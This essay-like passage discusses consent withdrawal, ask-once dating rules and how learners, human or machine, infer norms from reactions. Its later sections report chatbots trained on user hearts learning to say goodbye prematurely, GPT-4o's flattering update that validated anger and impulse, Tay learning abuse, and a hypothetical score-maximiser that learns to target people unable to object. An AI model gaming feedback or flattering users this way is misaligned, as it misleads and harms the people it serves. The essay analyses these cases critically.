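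Several obvious explanations fail to show why withdrawing consent cancels it. Alfred might hate having his wishes ignored, but it is also wrong to cross Bethany's lawn after she has withdrawn permission, even if she isn't there to see it. Alfred's consent may have been conditional on his not changing his mind, but he could withdraw it even if he had called it unconditional. Autonomy doesn't explain it either, because Alfred made the earlier decision himself, and a friend who acted on it would still be letting him run his own life. If yesterday's consent lapsed because only the present is real, or because yesterday's Alfred was in effect another person, yesterday's promises would lapse too.

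Dougherty therefore compares the rules we could live by. Under INITIAL CONSENT, consent would work like a promise, and nobody could take it back. This would suit people who want to commit themselves, and cautious people could still consent only on condition that they feel the same on the day. But people forget to add conditions. For example, Antonio, deeply in love, tells his boyfriend to come into his home whenever he likes, and they later become bitter enemies. Under PRESENT DISSENT, people may instead back out of things they would have been glad of, though they can reduce that risk by promising not to. Dougherty thinks that unwanted access to our bodies and homes is the worse problem, but accepts that this comparison may not settle the matter.

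The stronger argument is that PRESENT DISSENT is easier to follow. After several drinks in a bar, Maria invites Daniel home for sex, but by the time they arrive she has changed her mind. If her first answer were binding, Daniel would have to remember exactly what she said and any conditions she attached. Under PRESENT DISSENT, he only has to listen to her, and nobody knows better than she does what she wants now.

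Dougherty also rejects OVERALL CONSENT, a rule under which people would weigh all of someone's past and present answers together. Dougherty doubts there is a definite way to do this, let alone one people could use in everyday life. A learner who treats refusals only as evidence is in effect following this rule. On the tenth morning, she adds the man's request to her tally, finds that he still seems to like the touch on balance, and carries on.

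The condition about a suitable state of mind could also tempt her. Dougherty thinks a surgeon may plausibly ignore a patient who agreed to an operation without anaesthetic and then, in pain and fear, asks the surgeon to stop. Sun disagrees, and discusses a video in which a woman called Jessica, about to jump from a cliff on a canyon swing, begs her boyfriend not to push her. He pushes her. She had told him earlier that he must push her if she couldn't jump, and she was glad afterwards. Sun argues that he still wronged her, because consent protects how we experience our bodies at the time as well as the choices we make when calm. We should require strong evidence that someone has consented but little evidence that they have withdrawn consent, since holding back from someone who had agreed isn't a comparable wrong. Sun accepts that overriding a refusal can be right on balance, as when a family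 commits a suicidal relative to hospital, but thinks the family has still done something to feel guilty about.

Sun discusses only high-stakes acts, but this asymmetry also fits the newcomer's case. She loses almost nothing by stopping. She also can't easily judge whether a near-stranger's "no" comes from drink, temper or panic, and she may want to conclude that it doesn't count.

### Opting out of a custom

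Even if the town's custom allows people to touch an acquaintance's arm, the man can opt out. Mason gives the example of Scottish crowds singing "Auld Lang Syne". At some point in the song, the person next to you will expect to take your hand and may do so without asking, but you can still refuse.

Caponetto takes a narrower view of refusal in *On silencing, authority, and the act of refusal*. On this view, a refusal has to answer an earlier question or invitation, and it carries authority only if the other person asked for permission. Mason replies that telling someone to stop what they have already begun is a refusal too. Caponetto's view would also, oddly, give the man more authority over a newcomer who politely asked permission than over one who just grabbed his arm.

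A person who objects to being touched doesn't have to show that the custom is bad or that his neighbours dislike it. There are limits to what he can rule out, as Tony found on the crowded bus, but he can refuse a touch on the arm because nobody needs one to say good morning. The English judges allow someone to touch a sleeve again after getting no response, but that doesn't cover a newcomer who has been told "please don't".

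Opting out may still be awkward. Mason distinguishes refusals that nobody minds, such as turning down a cup of tea, from those that we are entitled to make but that others consider rude, such as declining to chat with a new neighbour over the fence. In a bar, a man who offers a woman a drink often treats her first "no" as the start of a negotiation. She can usually end it by saying that she's married, but if she keeps politely refusing without giving a reason, he may act as though she were being rude. Mason suggests that the more normal it seems for a person to have to justify a refusal, the less authority they have in practice. If the newcomer answers a man's "please don't" with "why not?", she makes him justify a decision that is his to make.

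### Learning from one refusal about the next person

For everyone else in town, the man's refusal is only evidence. The newcomer can decide when to stop by keeping a running count of reactions. Suppose she starts with a belief worth four welcome reactions and one unwelcome one. The chance that the next resident will welcome the touch is then 4/5, or 0.8. After w more welcome reactions and u more unwelcome ones, it is:

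(4 + w) / (5 + w + u)

One unwelcome reaction lowers the estimated chance of a welcome one to 4/6, or about 0.67. That is below the threshold of 0.8 for a learner who counts only the recipient's interests, so that learner should stop. A learner who also counts the benefit to others has a threshold of 0.6 and should stop after a second unwelcome reaction, which lowers the estimate to 4/7, or about 0.57.

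After one unwelcome reaction, she would need four welcome ones to get back to 0.8. She has stopped touching people, so she can't get them that way. She can still watch and ask, and if residents start reaching for her arm, she gets good evidence without imposing on anyone.

She can stop too early or too late. Suppose she keeps meeting new people, always sees how they really feel, and touches arms until her estimate falls below the threshold she has chosen. The formula then gives these results:

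| Threshold | If nine in ten would welcome the touch: chance that she eventually gives it up | If only half would: average number of unwelcome touches before she stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 44% | about 1 |
| 0.6 | about 1% | about 7 |

With the stricter threshold, she has a substantial chance of dropping a custom that nearly everyone likes, and people may find her a little cold. With the looser one, she rarely makes that mistake, but in a divided town about seven people have to put up with an unwelcome touch before she stops. Other people bear most of the harm if she stops late, whereas she bears much of it herself if she stops early. Because she can shake hands instead, she has good reason to prefer the stricter threshold.

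This calculation treats residents as interchangeable. If both bad reactions came from older men at the market, she has learned more about older men than about the young women in her office. It also gives a raised eyebrow the same weight as a shudder.

Hidden displeasure is a more serious problem. If 60 of every 100 residents welcome the touch and half of the other 40 hide their dislike, 80 will seem to welcome it. Her estimate will settle near 80% when the true figure is 60%, and she could go on for years without any sign that she should stop.

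### Asking only once

A fixed rule can replace some of this guesswork. *How Google, Facebook and Amazon Handle Office Romances* (Zipkin, 2018) quotes Heidi Swartz, Facebook's global head of employment law, on a rule the company taught its staff. If you ask a colleague on a date and they say no, "you don't get to ask again", and "I'm busy" or "I can't that night" counts as a no.

It is less clear whether Google had the same rule. The World Economic Forum's *Asking out a coworker on a date is okay. But only once*, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report, attributed it to both companies. But a Google spokesperson said the company had no formal rule about how many times an employee could ask out a coworker, according to Gizmodo. ATD's *#MeToo Movement Is Making Companies Rethink Employee Dating* (2019), from an association for workplace trainers, still listed Google among companies with such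 a rule, along with Airbnb and Netflix. A Netflix spokesperson said that repeated requests for a date can make a workplace feel hostile.

Counting "I'm busy" as a no fits the way people talk. *"Next Time" Means "No"* (Clausen, 2020) draws on work by the psychologist Celia Kitzinger and the social scientist Hannah Frith, who found that people usually accept an invitation immediately and plainly. When they decline one, they tend to pause, say "well", offer a compliment, give an excuse or suggest another time, and listeners understand that they are declining.

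Some people who turn down an invitation because they're busy really are busy, but if they want to go, they can easily add "how about Saturday?" Someone who doesn't want to go may find it hard to be blunter, so it makes sense to let the person who declined make the next suggestion. Clausen proposes a similar rule for sex, under which all sexual contact has to stop after any refusal unless the person who refused chooses to start again. This lets people change their minds and gives their partners a clear sign that they have.

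Persistence is tempting because it often works. In *Once Bitten, Twice Shy*, Newark, Flynn and Bohns (2014) had 19 students each ask 15 strangers to fill in a questionnaire and then, whatever the answer, to post a letter. A third of the strangers agreed to the questionnaire. Of those who refused, 43% agreed to post the letter, although the students had predicted 18%. *Researchers* (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2013), a news item about the research, concluded that people should ask for help more readily.

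That may be good advice about posting letters, but a yes that follows a no is weak evidence of welcome. Newark and colleagues also asked people to recall turning down a favour and then imagine the same person asking for another. Participants expected to feel uncomfortable about refusing twice, which helped explain why they thought they might agree. The study involved two different favours, so it doesn't show how often people give in when someone repeats the same request. It suggests, though, that the newcomer needn't be afraid to ask the man for directions after he has refused the touch.

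The ask-once rule must prevent some relationships that both people would have enjoyed. The World Economic Forum cites a 2017 survey in which 41% of workers had dated a colleague, and nearly a third of those relationships led to marriage. These figures don't show how many relationships began after a first refusal. The couples who lose out are probably those in which one person really was busy but too shy to suggest another day.

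The rule also does nothing about the first unwelcome invitation, because it takes effect only after a refusal. If forty colleagues each ask the same woman out once, all of them have followed it. Even one request from a manager may be hard to refuse. People can also disagree about what counts as asking. Anna Wood, who used to work at Google, told the *Wall Street Journal* that she had gone on "accidental dates", which she took to be friendly drinks after work. Someone could suggest such drinks every week without admitting to having asked for a date.

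### How much to give up

The newcomer can stop touching this man's arm, stop touching people's arms, or stop approaching people at all. She must stop touching his arm as soon as he refuses, however good her estimate of what he likes. She may wonder whether he also objects to a pat on the back. Clausen argues that someone who says "let's chill" during sexual contact is asking for a pause in all of it, not only the latest step. The newcomer should interpret the man's refusal just as broadly and stop touching him altogether, but she should still say good morning to him.

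Whether to stop touching arms altogether is more a matter of judgment, because one resident can't refuse on behalf of another. It depends on how likely she thinks other residents are to object and on what she could do instead. A handshake is a good substitute for a touch on the arm, so she can give up early. A foreigner who has made two bad jokes in a new language has more reason to try a third, since it's hard to make friends without joking.

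She would seldom be right to stop approaching people. Two residents who dislike the touch have not refused to talk with her, and the students' low predictions suggest that people read too much into a refusal. If she withdraws, she will also get no more reactions that might correct her, and could believe for years that the town dislikes her. She has better reason to pause if she keeps upsetting people and can't see why. She could then avoid strangers until a friend has watched her greet someone and told her what she's doing wrong.

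### When refusals are hard to recognise

One objection to strict stopping rules is that they are hardest on people who find signals difficult to read, including some autistic people and many foreigners. They are more likely to use up their one invitation at a bad moment, or to take "I'm busy" literally, ask again, and get into trouble. Clausen and the researchers she cites largely dismiss men's claims not to understand indirect refusals, because studies show that young men recognise even subtle ones. That is a fair answer to most such claims, but it doesn't show that everyone can recognise these refusals, especially people who learned their manners in another country.

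The best reply is that clear rules help these people most. Someone who can't tell a polite excuse from a real one doesn't have to if the rule counts both as a no. If their employer only told them not to be pushy, they would have to rely on intuition they lack.

A rule about when to stop works only if somebody explains it, including how it applies to phrases like "I'm busy", before holding people to it. Facebook ran training sessions, where staff also discussed how the effect of a remark like "nice dress" depends on the tone and on how often someone says it. Nobody runs sessions like that for people who move to a town. Even if somebody explains the rule well, newcomers learn from it only when to stop, not whom to approach, so they may still be refused more often than others and lose more chances.

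Still, the newcomer's difficulty reading the man doesn't reduce his authority over his own arm. If she isn't sure whether he has refused, she should assume he has and leave the next move to him.

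## Machines that learn norms from the people they meet

Some machines learn norms in roughly the way the newcomer does. The machine acts, gets a reaction, and adjusts the rule it used to choose the act. Engineers usually turn the reaction into a score. In reinforcement learning, a common method, a program estimates how well each act scores in each situation, favours acts with high estimates, and revises an estimate when the result is better or worse than expected. Some programs can also learn from a correction in words.

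A program can't learn whether an untried act would score better unless it sometimes tries one. Computer scientists call this exploration: acting partly to find out what happens, even when a familiar act is expected to score better now. If the act affects other people, they share in any bad results, often without having agreed to the trial.

### A newcomer in a simulated café

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in much the same position as the woman in the street. The model controls a figure with an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, on a grid laid out as a café, a shop or a post office. Six to ten figures share the space, and all of them are subject to a rule that nobody tells the model. The rules are arbitrary so that the model can't already know them. For example, one forbids entering a marked zone, and another makes people queue in a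 zigzag.

At each step, the model receives everyone's position and last action, and whether anyone has just broken the rule. It then moves its figure one square or waits. A forbidden move still goes through, but the figure gets a red X and loses points. Before the next step, the model records its current guess at the rule and a confidence level. After 200 steps, the researchers stop updating the guess and send the figure on new errands. The figure succeeds only if it finishes an errand without breaking the rule.

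The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, succeeded 55.3% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 44.0% of the time, but 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule, so it mostly had trouble working out the rule. Newer models may do better. The best human score on each rule averaged 88%, which somewhat overstates how well people do because it leaves out the weaker players.

The models' beliefs improved most after the models broke the rule themselves, less after they saw others punished, and hardly at all after they saw others behave properly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. It saw other figures make 173 such moves without punishment, but revised the belief only after its own move drew a penalty. People who played the game said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and making their own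 mistakes. A learner that can't learn much by watching has to offend more people to learn the same rule. Training a small model on the task raised its success on unfamiliar rules from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from how others behaved.

NormGym is easier than a town in one respect, because every violation draws an immediate and public red X. In a town, the reaction may be a polite smile, and a program that maximises its score will treat hidden dislike as no dislike. Suppose an act earns the program 1 point, a visible objection costs it 4, and 30% of people mind. If q is again the share of those who mind but stay polite, the act scores on average:

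1 − 4 × 0.3 × (1 − q)

If nobody hides their dislike, the average is −0.2 and the program learns to stop. If half of them hide it, the average is +0.4 and the program carries on. Among people who need their tips, 90% might hide it, which would make the average 0.88. If the program could choose whom to direct the act at, it would learn to pick people who could lose income by objecting, although nobody designed it to.

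### Hints and punishments

*Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) uses a simulated pandemic to test whether agents learn norms better from softer reactions. A hundred agents, 30 of them infected at the start, learn by reinforcement as they move between their homes, a park, a café and a clinic. Healthy agents object in several ways to agents who go out looking ill. A sanction forces the offender into quarantine. A "tell" is an explicit warning that this could happen, and a "hint" is something like a cold manner, which the offender has to interpret. The offender treats both as possible future sanctions, giving a tell half the weight of a real sanction and a hint 30%.

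The researchers compared five societies. In one, agents never reacted to each other. In the other four, the overall reaction rate was 38%. In one of these four, every reaction was a sanction. In the other three, sanctions made up 20 of the 38 percentage points, and the remaining 18 were tells, hints or displays of emotion, which felt good or bad at the time but carried no warning about the future.

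| Reactions in the society | Healthy at the end | Died | Vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 41.0% | 82.4% |
| Sanctions only | 77.6% | 19.8% | 36.7% |
| Sanctions and tells | 76.3% | 20.8% | 35.3% |
| Sanctions and emotions | 67.1% | 29.1% | 32.7% |
| Sanctions and hints | 97.5% | 2.1% | 93.6% |

The society with hints did best by a wide margin, and its agents also achieved more of their own goals. Gentleness alone can't explain this, because the society with displays of emotion did worse than the one with only sanctions. Hints had an immediate effect and warned of what might follow. Vaccination probably accounts for much of the difference too, since infected agents stayed home at least 95% of the time in all four societies with reactions.

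Tzeng and colleagues assumed that agents understand one another and react honestly, though they acknowledge that people may deceive each other or withhold information. The simulation therefore gives some support to the idea that the man need only give the newcomer a hint, provided she can understand it. It doesn't show that hints would work without punishment, because agents in the society with hints could still be quarantined.

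### Experiments that run themselves

A program that jumps the queue in a simulation wrongs nobody, but companies also let programs explore on their customers. *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), by Bird, Barocas and colleagues, gave an early statement of the ethical problem. Computer scientists had long run large experiments on users, but new systems were beginning to choose for themselves what to try. Bird and colleagues thought this urgent because such experiments were reaching services that whole populations depend on, such as transport and healthcare. Their slides applied three principles from research ethics: respect for persons (protecting users' autonomy), beneficence (minimising the risk to them) and justice (distributing that risk fairly). Microsoft's *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation* (2016), a page about the same project, noted that there had been very little debate about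 such experiments, even among scientists.

*Workshop on the Ethics of Online Experimentation* argues that a company testing its software is experimenting on people, even when the test is purely technical, because the test varies what users experience. For example, a company might slow down a page to see how users respond.

Since then, autonomous experiments have reached millions of people. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Meta built to fight scraping, the automated collection of people's data from Facebook and Instagram. When a classifier flags an account as probably automated, the system predicts how each possible response would affect the scraping and the account holder's use of the site, and picks one. It can do nothing, make the account holder log in again, or temporarily disable the account. On Instagram it can also show a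 warning or a puzzle that is hard for bots. The system sometimes tries responses other than the one it predicts will work best, and it retrains daily on the results.

In 2023 Meta tested the system on about 2.1 million flagged accounts. A random half got responses from the learning system, and the other half got responses from fixed rules. The learning system reduced scraping by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook compared with the rules, with no statistically significant harm to measures of user experience.

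Meta didn't ask the account holders for consent to the experiment. Wilson and colleagues explain that they couldn't predict whom the classifiers would flag, so they would have had to ask either every user or each person at the moment the system acted. They add that asking would have taken a lot of engineering, that people might behave differently if they knew about the study, and that those who agreed might not be typical. Meta's reviewers relied instead on the company's agreement and on the terms of service that every user had accepted.

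Nobody needs a scraper's permission to stop the scraping, so only users whom the classifiers flagged by mistake might have a complaint. Wilson and colleagues put the classifiers' precision above 90%, but if a tenth of the flags were wrong, the learning system made decisions about some 100,000 ordinary users. Meta couldn't have asked only those people in advance, but it could have offered everyone a way to opt out of the experiment, or told people afterwards, as the Canadian transfusion trial does. Scrapers might have opted out too, which would have made the results less reliable, but Wilson and colleagues admit that nobody has rigorously tested how much asking for consent would distort such a study.

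In Meta's favour, the fixed rules on Instagram disabled any account with a high enough score, whereas the learning system could choose a milder response, so an innocent user may have been better off in the experimental group. The system also tracked two signs that it was being too harsh. One was the number of days each account was active, which would fall if its responses put people off, and the other was bug reports, which it counted as a sign of mistaken responses. It predicted activity fairly well but bug reports badly, partly because fewer than three accounts in a thousand filed one. On a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1, its error on Instagram was 0.24 for active days and 1.13 for bug reports. Wilson and colleagues also mention "power users", who do nothing wrong but use the site so heavily that they look automated. They are so few that treating them too harshly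 hardly changes the averages the system is meant to protect.

### When the law requires asking

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires consent for some experiments on people with AI systems. It lets companies test certain high-risk systems, including ones that sort job applicants or recognise emotions, in real conditions before release. Under Article 60, the company needs an approved plan, normally has to finish within six months, and must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Article 61 requires it to get each person's freely given consent beforehand, after explaining the test's purpose, its length, any inconvenience it may cause and how to withdraw. People can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Both articles apply from 2 August 2026.

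The Act makes an exception for law enforcement when asking for consent would make the test impossible. The test must not have any negative effect on the participants, and the testers must delete the participants' personal data afterwards. Meta similarly argued that it couldn't ask for consent, but the exception covers only law enforcement.

Most of the learning described here probably falls outside these articles. Adjusting a general chatbot to users' ratings isn't on the list of high-risk uses, and a product that keeps learning after its release is no longer in pre-release testing. But a robot that judged from a man's face whether he minded a touch might well count as an emotion recognition system. Its makers could then need his documented consent before testing it on him in the street.

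### Hearts and thumbs

Polite people can mislead a learner by hiding their dislike. Sincere approval can also mislead a chatbot that learns from its users, because people may approve of something that doesn't serve them well.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot partly on the "Love" reactions, shown as hearts, that users can attach to its messages. They first used a million examples from real conversations to build a model that predicts how likely a message is to get a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, all rewarded for helpfulness and safety as scored by models trained on expert annotators' judgments. The second version also got a small reward for predicted hearts, and the third got a larger one. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

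| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often sent a heart to end a conversation warmly, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, in one case answering a user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat, and in another saying goodbye turn after turn. Users also tended not to send hearts when the chatbot refused a request, even when it was right to refuse.

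Only about one message in a thousand got a heart, and the 28% increase raised that to about 1.28 in a thousand. The training therefore depended on reactions to very few messages, mostly in emotional conversations such as role-play and relationship advice. Han and colleagues recommend keeping the weight on hearts low and checking helpfulness and safety separately.

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

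Before the launch, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, though some expert testers thought it seemed slightly off. OpenAI went with the users and released the update, then began withdrawing it within days. The users' approval may have been sincere. But a person who is angry with her sister may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that takes her side, and that rating doesn't show whether the advice was good for her. Her sister doesn't get to rate it.

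In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help, since people can judge advice better after living with the results. But a chatbot people use every day also influences what they find satisfying, just as the newcomer could get the man used to her touch by repeating it every morning.

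### Limits that feedback can't change

The main example in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter to learn from the people it talked to. Some of them taught it racist and misogynistic remarks, and Microsoft took it down the same day. Olson argues that if a machine learns norms only from feedback, its behavior depends on whom it happens to meet. It may behave well if it meets decent people, but it would have learned the opposite just as readily from others. Olson concludes that it needs some moral principles that feedback can't override, such as a principle against harming people.

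Olson wants some of a machine's norms to be fixed and others to be learned from people. Whether to wear a suit to a meeting has to be learned, because it depends only on local custom. To test whether a machine can tell the two kinds apart, Olson proposes training it on a set of ordinary judgments and then on the same set with the verdicts reversed. Its judgments about conventions should change, but it should still judge that hitting people with a bat is wrong.

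Olson takes seriously the objection that somebody has to choose the fixed principles. The machine would depend on its programmers instead of the people it meets, and the programmers might be wrong too. Olson replies that very abstract principles depend less on any one society's outlook. But a more abstract principle also gives the machine less guidance. "Don't harm people" doesn't settle whether a touch on the arm is harmful. It can also be hard to say which rules are mere conventions. Olson's example of a violation of convention is a boy entering a girls' bathroom, which many people would consider a matter of the girls' privacy.

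Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, tested one fixed principle from the philosopher John Rawls, which is to make the worst-off as well off as possible. Their simulated agents gather berries and can throw them to each other. An agent gains points if its act helps whoever is worst off, and loses points if it could have helped but didn't. The resulting societies were fairer than those of agents without the principle, and had higher overall welfare. However, these agents could directly observe how well everyone was doing, and the newcomer's difficulty is that she cannot observe this.

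The objection is weaker against limits that protect people's say over what happens to them. If programmers build in a fixed rule that a machine must stop when someone tells it to, they don't have to decide what is good for that person. The rule would also have to hold however many people had enjoyed the act before, and a learner that treats a refusal as one more low score can't guarantee that.

### What is different about a machine

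The newcomer greets perhaps thirty people a day, whereas ChatGPT had 500 million users a week when OpenAI released its flattering update. With that many users, it is dangerous to count everyone's benefit when deciding what to try. Suppose a lesson is worth only a hundred-thousandth of a unit to each user. Its total value, v in the earlier formula, is then 5,000, compared with 4 units of harm from an unwelcome touch. The threshold that counts everyone's benefit falls to zero, and it would stay there even if the act were a thousand times as harmful. A company of that size can justify almost any trial this way, so it has more reason than the newcomer to ask whether the trial is acceptable to the person who undergoes it.

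Copies of a machine can share what they learn. Twenty newcomers each had to discover that the bread seller dislikes the touch, but only one of twenty robots would need to. They can share mistakes just as easily. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, point out that an ordinary reinforcement learner doesn't distinguish one person's preferences from the norms of a community. If the bread seller flinches because of a sore shoulder, every copy could become more distant with everybody. A robot that has learned the customs of one town should also start again, more cautiously, in the next.

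A machine can rehearse far more than a person can. Malle and colleagues suggest beginning with a survey of the community. In one study, they showed 80 people pictures of places such as a library and a restaurant and asked what people there are supposed to do or not allowed to do. The answers give the robot a first set of norms. It then plays a game in which it proposes actions and people correct it, and later practises in virtual reality. The physical robot meets people only after it does well there. Like the friend who lets the newcomer practise on him, the people who correct the robot have agreed to take part, so they can't show exactly how a stranger would react. But developers who skip these steps have little excuse for mistakes that rehearsal would have prevented.

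The man may one day give the newcomer a hug she doesn't want, so each has some reason to be patient with the other. He poses no such risk to a robot waiter or to Meta's enforcement system, so the company that profits from the machine's learning has to offer him something else in return, such as a better service or an easy way to opt out.

It can also be unclear who should answer for a mistake. The users who sent hearts helped train a chatbot to say goodbye too soon, but none of them asked for that. OpenAI accepted that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". That seems right, since the company chose which reactions to count and how much weight to give them. If people can be owed something for an innocent mistake, a company still owes it when its program learned the behaviour from users.

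Even after a program stops making a mistake, someone may still have to repair the harm it caused. A bug in Instagram's identity check, which asked people for photos of their face, once prevented some of them from completing it. Meta's system stopped choosing that check within two days, without an engineer intervening, but the people who were already stuck still needed someone to let them back in.
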